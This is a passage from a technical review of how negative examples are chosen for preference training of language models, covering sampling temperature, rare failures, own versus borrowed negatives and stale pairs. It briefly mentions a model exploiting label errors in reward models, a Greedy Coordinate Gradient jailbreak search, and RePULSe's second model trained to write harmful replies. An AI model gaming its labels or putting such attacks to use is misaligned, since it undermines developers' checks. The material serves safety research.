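$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} P(u)^{1/T}}$$

Take the earlier example, in which the model has written "You are" and gives "right" a probability of 0.35, "forgiven" 0.30, "kind" 0.17 and "stupid" 0.10. Let the remaining 0.08 be spread evenly over 4,000 other words:

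| Temperature | "right" | "stupid" | The 4,000 other words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

A low temperature makes the insult rarer. A high temperature also makes it rarer, because most draws then go to words that make little sense. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 would prevent this by first limiting the choices to the four named words. A temperature of 1.5 would then raise the probability of "stupid" to 0.15.

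The right amount of sampling randomness depends on the fault. Low randomness brings out loops, as in Click's repetition task, while rare insults are easier to find with more randomness. A batch also needs variety, because twenty nearly identical replies may contain only one kind of fault, so the model gets no training against the others.

Diverse beam search is another way to get varied outputs. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by one token, keeps the most probable results and repeats. The finished outputs often differ by only a word or two. The diverse version divides the partial outputs into groups that choose their next tokens in turn, and it lowers the score of any token that an earlier group has just chosen. Suppose the partial output in each of four groups is "You are", and the penalty is 1.5 nats for each earlier use. The first group picks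 "right", the most probable word. The penalty then lowers the score of "right" from −1.05 to −2.55, so the second group picks "forgiven" at −1.20. The third picks "kind" and the fourth "stupid". Four ordinary samples would include the insult about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues used this kind of search in BRIO to obtain different summaries of the same article. A developer can't use its outputs to estimate how common a fault is, because the search does not choose outputs in proportion to their probability.

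### CoNT: own outputs against unrelated ones

A developer could also skip this sampling and take negatives from the training data. For a translation model, the correct translations of the other sentences in the same training batch are all wrong answers to the current one. These in-batch negatives cost nothing to generate. An, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *CONT*, tested whether adding the model's own outputs, found by diverse beam search, improves on them. The scores below measure word overlap with human translations and summaries (BLEU and ROUGE-1), and higher is better:

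| Task | Ordinary training | In-batch negatives only | Own outputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 28.21 | 29.86 | 30.91 |
| German to English | 34.18 | 34.47 | 35.55 |
| English to German | 27.30 | 27.41 | 28.04 |
| Summaries, XSum | 36.10 | 37.76 | 39.66 |
| Summaries, Multi-News | 42.36 | 43.04 | 44.08 |

The model's own outputs helped in every task. An and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations and found that ordinary training had already moved unrelated sentences away from the correct translation. In-batch negatives mostly widened that gap and did little to separate good translations from flawed ones, which the model has to do when generating text.

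The benefit of adding the model's own outputs depended on the loss. The results above come from a loss that ranks the candidates and requires a larger gap between those further apart in quality. With InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss that treats all negatives alike, adding them improved German-to-English translation by only 0.01 points and English-to-German by 0.07, though the Romanian model still gained 1.85. A search for probable outputs returns some excellent translations, and InfoNCE pushes those away as strongly as the poor ones.

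CoNT's loss compares representations of the source and the output instead of their probabilities, so it is not a pure test of likelihood-based training. CoNT also uses the learned similarity to choose among candidates when the model generates text. Without that step, the versions that used the model's own outputs still led in all three translation tasks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Training took two to four times as long as usual.

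### How random, and how many

More recent studies have varied the temperature for DPO. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled five replies per prompt from Gemma-2-9B and used the best and the worst as a pair. At temperatures of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the trained models won 70.9%, 71.9%, 72.4% and 70.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 instructions. Higher temperatures increased the difference in quality within each pair, but also moved the replies further from what the model would normally write. The win rates differ by less than two points, and a stronger model had written the first few tokens of each reply, so the results are weak evidence for using 0.7 in general.

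*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found a different best temperature, about 0.9, for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Lowering the temperature to that point helped because the worse replies became harder to tell from the better ones, which gave the model more to learn. Below it, the replies were so alike that training got worse. The best temperature varied between models, so developers probably have to find it by checking when their samples start to repeat.

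*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) splits sampling into two steps. The model first samples an intent, a brief indication of what the reply will be about, and then samples the reply. When the samples were used for DPO training, setting a higher temperature for the intent than for the reply gave better replies at the same level of diversity, with reward more than 25% higher at some levels. The split made no difference on another benchmark. The approach looks useful for finding faults that depend on subject matter, since the replies can cover more topics without becoming incoherent.

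Sampling more replies per prompt does not always improve the training data. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest for four models, and results fluctuated or declined as they raised the number of samples from 5 to 200. They then treated the scores for each prompt as a bell curve and trained 84 models on positives and negatives from different points along it. The best negatives lay about two standard deviations below the mean. Using the very worst replies as negatives gave the lowest training loss but a weaker model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

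Their practical rule is to take the negative from five random samples and the positive from all the samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but on a bell curve it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, compared with 2.7 for the worst of 200. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 49.1% of comparisons under the new rule and 42.0% under the old one. But another team's run with five samples had reached 48.2%, so using eighty times as many samples added perhaps one point.

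These experiments measure general helpfulness, where a negative only has to be worse than the positive. But a developer trying to eliminate one dangerous kind of reply has to find examples of it, even if they are rare.

### When failures are rare

If each output fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model fails once in 1,000 replies, a batch of twenty samples has about a 2% chance of containing a failure. A developer needs 693 samples for an even chance of seeing one, and 2,995 for a 95% chance. Sampling across many prompts can produce enough failures to train on. Click's run produced nearly 700,000 replies, which would include about 700 failures at this rate. If the model failed once in a million replies, the same run would have about an even chance of containing none. Zhao and colleagues point out that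 deployed models may receive billions of queries. At one failure in a million, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

Successful training makes the shortage of bad outputs worse. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 samples per round and each round cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. If the failure rate starts at 1 in 1,000, the first round has about 100 negatives, the second 10 and the third 1. The number of false positives does not fall in the same way, so they make up a growing share of the flagged outputs. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it.

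Developers often seek out provocative prompts (e.g. He and Glass; Xu et al.). These prompts produce more failures, but ordinary users may never type them.

### RePULSe: a second model that finds the failures

Zhao and colleagues keep the prompts and change how they sample the replies. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write bad outputs and trains the main model to make those outputs less likely. The second model can start as a copy of the main model.

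The second model needs something to aim at. Writing $P$ for the main model and $r$ for the reward, RePULSe defines a target distribution:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the target favours low rewards, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Imagine a prompt with only three possible replies, and $\lambda = 2$:

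| Reply | Probability under the main model | Reward | Probability × $e^{-2r}$ | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.900 | 2 | 0.016 | 3% |
| Dull | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 | 19% |
| Insulting | 0.001 | −3 | 0.403 | 78% |

The insult rises from one reply in a thousand to more than three in four. Because the formula includes $P$, the target favours bad outputs that the main model might produce over gibberish it never would. The target also changes as the main model learns. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked less well.

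Zhao and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no target, which keeps every output below a reward threshold and drops the rest, but it did worse too. When no sample falls below the threshold, the second model gets no guidance, while the graded version always favours the lowest-reward samples available.

The second model, $Q$, only approximates the target, so RePULSe corrects its samples with importance weights. It draws $K$ outputs from $Q$ and computes

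$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda\, r(x,y_i)}}{Q(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \tilde{w}_j}$$

An output that $Q$ produces too often relative to the target gets a smaller weight. Suppose $Q$ gives the insulting reply a probability of 0.5, the dull one 0.3 and the helpful one 0.2, and that the batch contains one of each. The weights are then 0.66, 0.27 and 0.07. The unknown $Z(x)$ appears in every term and cancels, which avoids having to compute it by summing over every possible output.

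The developers train $Q$ by minimising the KL divergence from the target to $Q$. The penalty is heavy wherever the target has probability and $Q$ has little, so $Q$ has to cover many kinds of failure. With the opposite direction, $Q$ could put nearly all its probability on one insult that reliably counts as a bad output.

The loss for the main model has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log P(y_i \mid x)$$

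The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own samples. The second part lowers the log-probability of the samples from $Q$, with the weights held fixed. An $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. This isn't a contrastive loss, because the bad outputs aren't paired with good ones. But a different loss could replace the second part, so a developer could presumably use $Q$ to supply the negatives for DPO.

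An earlier version raised the probability of bad samples that scored above the batch average and lowered the probability of the rest. Since almost the whole batch was bad, the main model learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst.

#### The two-token test

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from the list of swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the failure rate exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the bad outputs, instead of estimating it from samples.

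Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the total but then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept reducing it and finished far lower, with almost the same average reward. However, this run had no KL penalty, and by the end the main models typically wrote things like "member member", a problem the average reward does not show. The second model wrote "member ass", which the classifier scored poorly but the word list did not include. With a strong KL penalty, the main model produced phrases such as "good man" and "world leader", and RePULSe still gave a better balance between reward and bad outputs than the other reinforcement learning methods tested.

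#### Tests on chat models

The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some designed to provoke harmful replies. SmolLM-135M-Instruct wrote up to 20 tokens per reply and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 100. Each model had its own reward model and a KL penalty. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or below −7 for Llama.

Each method has settings that trade average performance against the number of bad outputs, so Zhao and colleagues compared the best combinations of the two that each method could reach. On prompts held out from training, RePULSe reached better combinations than the other methods with both models. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared in the range where bad outputs were already rare, which is where the method should help most. The size of the improvement is hard to state because the comparisons were published as charts without exact values. The test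 is also partly circular, like Click's, because Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to guide the training and to count the bad outputs.

One of the alternatives was RePULSe without its second model. It used the same target and the same kind of weights but drew all its samples from the main model. The full method reached better combinations, so the weights alone don't explain the benefit. They can only emphasise insults that the model has already sampled.

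RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a harmful reply more likely when added to a prompt. The attack succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, but Zhao and colleagues ran it on only ten prompts.

#### Costs and limits

Each step needs samples from both models, which roughly doubles the computing time. For a fair comparison, every method used the same total number of samples in the experiments, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. Its lead was larger when all methods made the same number of updates.

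RePULSe does better in the fair comparison only when the main model has little left to gain from ordinary training. With weaker KL penalties, the main model was still improving when the runs ended, and standard methods with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them eventually, but they lacked the computing power to check.

It is also unclear whether the method works at larger scale, since the models tested were small by current standards and wrote short replies. A well-trained model rarely produces bad outputs at the start, so the second model may have too few to learn from. The second model's negatives also vary in usefulness. On harmful prompts it wrote harmful replies, but on ordinary ones it tended to write nonsense, such as muddled instructions for using a plunger. If the method works on a highly capable model, the developer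 ends up with a second capable model trained to be harmful, which could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

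## Own mistakes or another model's, fresh or stale

A developer who is short of failures can sample them from existing models instead of training a second model to produce them. Smaller models fail often and take little compute to sample from. Researchers disagree about whether another model's failures make good negatives. Several experiments in 2024 and 2025 favoured a model's own outputs. But in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on coding and mathematics, and found that smaller models' failures generally improved them more than their own failures did.

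### The case for a model's own mistakes

The chance that a model gives a bad reply to a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the bad replies it could give:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{B}} P(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of bad replies. Sampling tends to find the largest terms in this sum because each reply is drawn in proportion to its probability. Suppose a chatbot gives one insult with probability 0.04, while an insult common in another model's replies has a probability of one in a billion under this chatbot. Halving the first probability lowers the failure rate by two percentage points, but halving the second barely changes it. Pushing down very unlikely outputs can also distort the rest of the distribution.

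The argument is weaker for long outputs. A model will almost never repeat a reply of several hundred tokens word for word, even if it wrote that reply itself. Training against the reply reduces failures only if the effect carries over to similar replies, and training against the model's own mistakes doesn't necessarily carry over best.

The best-known early comparison is *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024). It separates on-policy sampling from the negative gradient, two ingredients that earlier debates had conflated. "Negative gradient" is the paper's term for any update that lowers the likelihood of certain outputs. Reinforcement learning usually has both ingredients, ordinary DPO has only the negative gradient, and ordinary fine-tuning has neither.

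Some of their tests used an artificial reward that depended only on the length of a reply:

| Task | What the reward favours | Effect of the two ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest replies, which the model rarely writes | Both helped |
| Skew Length | The shortest replies, with training data that look unlike the model's own | Both helped, on-policy sampling more than in Min Length |
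| Mode Length | Replies of average length, which the model already writes | Neither made much difference |

In the first two tasks, a version of DPO that kept sampling new pairs from the current model did best. In Mode Length, all methods performed about equally, because the model's likely outputs were already good and training had little probability to move.

By this logic, getting rid of a stock name such as "Elara" resembles Min Length, since the model has to stop producing some of its most likely outputs. Fixing a chatbot that is rude once in a thousand replies is closer to Mode Length. But a failure that rare would barely change an average like the length measured in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from training on the model's own bad outputs in that case. Tajwar and colleagues also sampled positives and negatives together, so their results can't separate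 the value of the model's own bad outputs from that of its own good ones.

### Style as a shortcut

Safety training gives the most striking results in favour of a model's own outputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety prompts but replies from different sources. They then gave each model 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and counted the replies that GPT-4o placed in its most harmful category:

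| Model | GPT-4o's reply over own | Larger model's reply over own | Best over worst from 11 models | Best over worst of own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 29% |

Models trained only on their own replies were the safest. The runs that took positives from GPT-4o or from larger models gave the worst results, though they also used the trained model's own replies as negatives. The table is therefore evidence against pairing a model's own negatives with another model's positives, but it gives little evidence about using a model's own negatives in general.

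Labelling may also have played a part. When GPT-4o or a larger model supplied the positive, the trained model's reply automatically became the negative, even if it was a good refusal. In the last two columns, a reward model picked the best and worst replies, so these columns are easier to compare with each other. They differ by 2 to 15 percentage points, though with 100 test requests, a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

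A second count, based on keywords, doesn't support the same ranking. In it, each of the six models did at least as well when trained on replies from all 11 models as when trained on its own. GPT-4o's verdicts are probably more reliable, because the keyword count detects stock refusals and a reply can be harmless without containing one. Still, the advantage of own replies over a large pool is less certain than it appears from the table.

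Wang and colleagues investigated why GPT-4o's positives worked so badly. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's replies from the model's own nearly every time. They concluded that the model had probably learned superficial differences between the two sets of replies, such as style, and very little about safety. They then took pairs with a positive from the original dataset and separately evened out the length, formatting and relevance of the replies. The attack success rate went from 51% to 49% with length evened out, 60% with formatting and 53% with relevance, so none of the three explains the problem alone.

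Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a difference in style reveals. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. The writer of the positives uses it in a share $p_c$ of replies and the writer of the negatives in a share $p_r$. If the two write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick out the positive with accuracy

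$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't help, because the clue is just as informative in the new pairs. If one model writes both replies and the label function doesn't depend on bullet points, the shares are equal and the classifier does no better than chance. A label function that favours bullet points would make the clue informative again.

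OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, gained an average of 4.80 points across four benchmarks when it trained on replies from many models, ranked by a judge. Its average score fell by 0.14 points when a larger model always wrote the positive reply and a smaller one from the same family always wrote the negative. Using more generators reduced the problem for most models, even without a judge.

Outputs from other models can still be useful in a mixture. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models on their own replies, on replies from a pool of other models, or on an equal mix. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own replies were better on mathematics prompts by 5.72 percentage points and on coding prompts by 7.02. Replies from other models were better for creative writing, by 2.85 points, and for personal recommendations, by 3.29. The mix did best overall:

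| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.36% | 8.52% |
| Other models' replies | 27.87% | 14.23% |
| Own replies | 27.28% | 15.17% |
| Equal mix | 29.41% | 20.64% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the benefit may come from variety, but adding variety by sampling the model more randomly didn't help. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.94% to 26.18%, because the replies got worse as they became more diverse. As in the earlier studies, the positives changed source along with the negatives.

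### Learning from two weaker models

A model can also improve by training on pairs in which both outputs are worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair, even if neither output is good. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the replies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which was made with much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0.

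An artificial test shows how far DPO can push a model beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per reply. Fine-tuning on replies with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO with three-heading replies as positives and two-heading replies as negatives raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two replies, and far past the positive one. A developer who uses DPO to make a fault rarer could overshoot too, for example by turning a slightly wordy model into a curt one.

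Geng and colleagues proved a version of the idea for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Write $\alpha_c$ for the cosine of this angle for the model that supplies the positives, $\alpha_r$ for the one that supplies the negatives and $\alpha_0$ for the model in training. With suitable training settings, the trained model very probably improves if

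$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the two suppliers lines up with the trained model's existing errors. Cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 63% and 80%. The left side is then 0.072, so the weaker models can improve the stronger one as long as $s$ stays below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, which keeps $s$ small. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may overlap more.

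Another of their experiments used the trained model's own outputs as positives and other models' outputs as negatives. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own replies to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the training data contained no replies better than those the model could already write.

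A difference in quality between the positive and negative outputs does not always help. Two of the 21 combinations of Qwen models made Tülu worse. In both cases, the positive came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the negative from one with 32 or 14 billion. Those negatives were probably better than anything Tülu wrote. Geng and colleagues suspect that training against them taught the model to avoid good behaviour, since the likelihood of both the positive and negative outputs fell. The worse reply in a pair can still be good, so a developer who borrows negatives from another model still has to check that they contain the fault the training is meant to remove.

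### When smaller models supply the failures

Cai and colleagues kept everything fixed except the source of the negatives. They call the model in training the student. Each student, a Qwen2.5 model, first went through ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's correct solutions to 75,752 programming problems. It then trained with DPO on 24,248 other problems. GPT-4o again supplied the positives, all of which passed the unit tests. The negatives were programs that failed at least one test, and they came from one of three sources:

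- the student itself, as it was when DPO started
- the original Qwen model of the same size, before it learned from GPT-4o
- a smaller model

Only the first counts as self-generated in the strict sense. For the test, each student wrote four programs for each of 5,000 new problems, and the score is the percentage that passed:

| Student | Before DPO | More fine-tuning on positives | Own failures | Original model's failures | Smaller Qwen models' failures |
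|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

All 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model beat both alternatives. DPO on their own failures made the two smaller students worse. Borrowed failures also took less computation to generate, an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% of what the original model of the student's size would have needed.

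The gap depends on how the student generates its answers. When the 14B student always chose the most probable token, it scored 63.3% after training on its own failures and 63.6% to 64.4% after training on smaller models' failures. With four randomly sampled attempts per problem, it solved 73.7% of the problems at least once after training on its own failures, compared with 73.1% to 74.0% after training on smaller models'. Training on its own failures seems to have made the student less consistent without reducing its ability to find a solution. Making its likely answers less probable may have spread probability over more alternatives, some of them wrong.

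The pattern in mathematics was similar but less regular. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 14B student scored 80.9% when trained against its own failures and 82.0% to 84.6% when trained against those of smaller models. The 72B student scored 91.8% with its own failures and 91.5% to 92.7% with those of smaller models, so failures from some smaller models were no better than its own.

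#### Mixing the sources

To check that the source itself was responsible, Cai and colleagues gave the 14B student a random mixture of failures from the original 14B model and from Llama-3.2-1B. The score rose with Llama's share:

| Share from Llama-3.2-1B | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73% |
| 25% | 61.58% |
| 50% | 62.04% |
| 75% | 62.67% |
| 100% | 63.28% |

The first quarter produced about half of the gain. A mixture with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a similar rise, from 59.58% to 62.63%, so the result doesn't depend on one model family.

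#### Gibberish, reassigned and shuffled failures

A wrong program might be useful because it makes a specific mistake on a specific problem. To test this, Cai and colleagues removed information from the negatives in stages. They first assigned each wrong program to a different problem, renaming its main function to fit and checking that it failed the new tests too. Next they shuffled the tokens of these reassigned programs. Finally, they used gibberish of the same length.

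| Student | Positives only | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Reassigned programs | Matched programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Gibberish negatives added little to fine-tuning on the positives alone, except for the 7B student. Reassigned programs, though unrelated to the problem, brought at least half of the full gain at every size. Even shuffled code helped a little. Much of the benefit therefore came from contrasting correct solutions with code-like text in general. Gibberish lost the most likelihood during training but did little for accuracy, so a large drop in the probability of the negatives does not guarantee a better model.

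#### Choosing less likely failures

Cai and colleagues suggest that a student's own failures are too close to what it already writes. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the main point of the task wrong. A program that returns the largest number, but never anything below zero, fails only when every number in the list is negative. Training against this second program corrects that smaller error but does nothing to reinforce picking the largest number, because the correct program and the flawed one both do that.

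Closeness here means the average log-probability per token under the student at the start of DPO. It was −0.09 nats for the 14B student's own failures and −0.38 for the 0.5B model's. A typical wrong program from the student was around 240 tokens long, so even its total probability was only about one in a billion.

To vary likelihood without changing the source, they drew eight wrong programs per problem from each model and selected for low likelihood, for high likelihood or at random. They kept only problems for which the three selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. The 14B student then scored as follows:

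| Source of the failures | Less likely | Random | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Less likely failures worked better for every source, but the differences are small, and likelihood can't be the whole explanation. The original 14B model's less likely failures averaged −0.36 nats per token, much less likely than the 7B model's "more likely" group at −0.18, but they gave a lower score, 59.91% against 61.47%. Cai and colleagues also examined the size of the updates and how the likelihoods moved during training, and neither explained the gap.

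### How far the findings conflict

The clearest apparent contradiction is in mathematics and code, where Li and Khashabi found that a model's own replies worked best, while Cai and colleagues found that its own failures worked worst. But Li and Khashabi changed the positives too. Both results may hold because a model learns well from its own correct solutions, which are within its ability, but gains little from its own wrong ones.

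The students in the 2026 study were also unusual because they had just learned to imitate GPT-4o, which then supplied the positives. Their failures were often near misses in the same style as the correct answers. When a developer trains a chatbot against insults, with the chatbot's own polite replies as positives, the two kinds of reply differ in the feature that the developer wants to change.

Training on another model's failures raised accuracy, even though GPT-4o wrote every positive and a different model wrote every negative, so the students could have told them apart by style alone. This shortcut may have done less harm because the students already wrote like GPT-4o, or because the positives had passed tests and were worth imitating anyway. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

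In a check on 512 fixed pairs, DPO lowered the log-likelihood of the 14B student's own failed programs by 16.3 nats on average, making them about 12 million times less likely. Yet a larger share of the student's new programs failed the tests than before training. In this setting, the argument for training a model against its own mistakes did not hold up for wrong programs in general.

It could still hold for a narrow fault. Nearly all stories with the name "Elara" share one recognisable feature, so lowering the probability of some should affect the others. Wrong programs have no such feature in common, and a model that avoids one bug can make another. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that even the label "wrong" made little difference to accuracy. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of mathematics answers by Nemotron-4B, in all four combinations of right and wrong.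 The scores ranged from 71.9% to 73.0%, up from 71.1% before training. Training the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones worked best, but the reverse also helped. Accuracy can evidently improve for reasons largely unrelated to the fault in the negative, so it is a poor guide to how well training removes a specific fault.

Settling the question would take an experiment that keeps the positives fixed, changes only the source of the negatives, and counts a narrow fault, such as insults, on new prompts. None of these studies did that. Until one does, the model's own outputs are the more cautious choice of negatives for a narrow fault, because the developer knows that the model produces that fault. For coding accuracy with a stronger model as teacher, a smaller model's failures worked better and take less compute to generate.

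### How negatives go stale

Self-generated negatives reflect the model's faults at the time it generated them. As training lowers their probability, the model's outputs change, and its remaining faults may not appear in any of the pairs.

The old pairs also lose their influence. In DPO, the weight of a pair in the next update is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin relative to the reference model and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. At the start $m$ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Cai and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and made one pass over the data. By the end, the average relative margin was about 10 nats for the 14B student's own failures and 53 nats for the 3B model's. A pair with the first margin still has a weight of about 0.28, but one with the second has less than 0.005, or about 1% of its original weight. Further passes over the borrowed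 pairs would have changed little, so continuing would have required new ones.

Tajwar and colleagues measured the effect of slight staleness in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update used 64 replies, but the model generated between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, the fourth update used replies from a model that was three updates old. In the Min Length task, the model learned faster and reached a better final result with fresher replies. This advantage was larger with the skewed data and disappeared in Mode Length, where the model had little to change.

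Using the same replies for several updates also reduces the amount of sampling needed. PPO did about as well with eight updates per reply as with one. A method that imitated the best of several samples improved with two updates per reply but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to a safeguard in PPO that limits the influence of outdated samples.

The safeguard compares an output's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the two, and let $A$ be the advantage, a number that is positive for outputs better than average and negative for worse ones. In its usual form, PPO maximises

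$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose a bad output has an advantage of −1. At first $\rho$ is 1, and training lowers the output's probability. Once $\rho$ falls below 0.8, the expression stays at −0.8 and the output no longer affects the update. If other updates have made the same output more likely, $\rho$ is above 1 and the downward pressure continues. Language-model training usually applies this rule to each token separately.

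PPO therefore stops lowering the probability of an old negative after a modest change and relies on new samples to expose the remaining mistakes. DPO has no such limit, because the weight of a pair shrinks but never reaches zero. One pass of DPO made the student's own failures millions of times less likely.

Developers who use DPO can get fresh negatives by sampling again after each round, or throughout training as Mistral does for Ministral 3. In the length experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, DPO with continual sampling learned much faster than DPO on a fixed dataset and reached a better result, except in Mode Length. It also beat PPO in these experiments. With Click, a second round reduced toxicity much less than the first.

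Fresh samples need new labels, and people can't label them fast enough to keep up with training. The developer has to rely on a classifier, a test or a reward model, and each new round gives the model another chance to exploit errors in the labels. Resampling is therefore most attractive for code and mathematics, where tests are fairly dependable, and for faults that a string-matching rule can catch. For toxicity, people would have to check some of the flagged outputs before each round.

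## Choosing which good output to set against each bad one

A developer who has labelled twenty samples for a prompt usually has several good outputs to pair with each bad one. The choice matters because the loss contains only the likelihoods of the two outputs, not the reason one was rejected. Training therefore reinforces every difference between them, including length, style and fluency.

### What a pair teaches

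Take the earlier prompt, "I think I made a mistake", with "You are stupid" as the negative and three possible positives:

| Possible positive | How it differs from the negative |
|---|---|
| "You are forgiven" | The last word |
| "No problem! Here are **three steps** to put it right", followed by a list | Tone, opening, length and formatting |
| "Mistake is okay for you it" | Tone and grammar |

The first positive shares the opening "You are" with the negative. Those two words have the same probabilities in both replies, so they cancel and the margin depends on a single position:

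$$\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x) = \log P(\text{forgiven} \mid x, \text{You are}) - \log P(\text{stupid} \mid x, \text{You are})$$

With the second positive, no terms in the loss cancel, so training lowers the probability of "You" as a first word, which also makes "You are right" less likely. It also favours long replies with bold text. The third positive trains the model to write kind but ungrammatical replies.

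Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the distribution that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss completely. Let $P_+$ be the distribution that supplies the positives and $P_-$ the one that supplies the negatives, and assume that the two outputs in a pair are independent. Then

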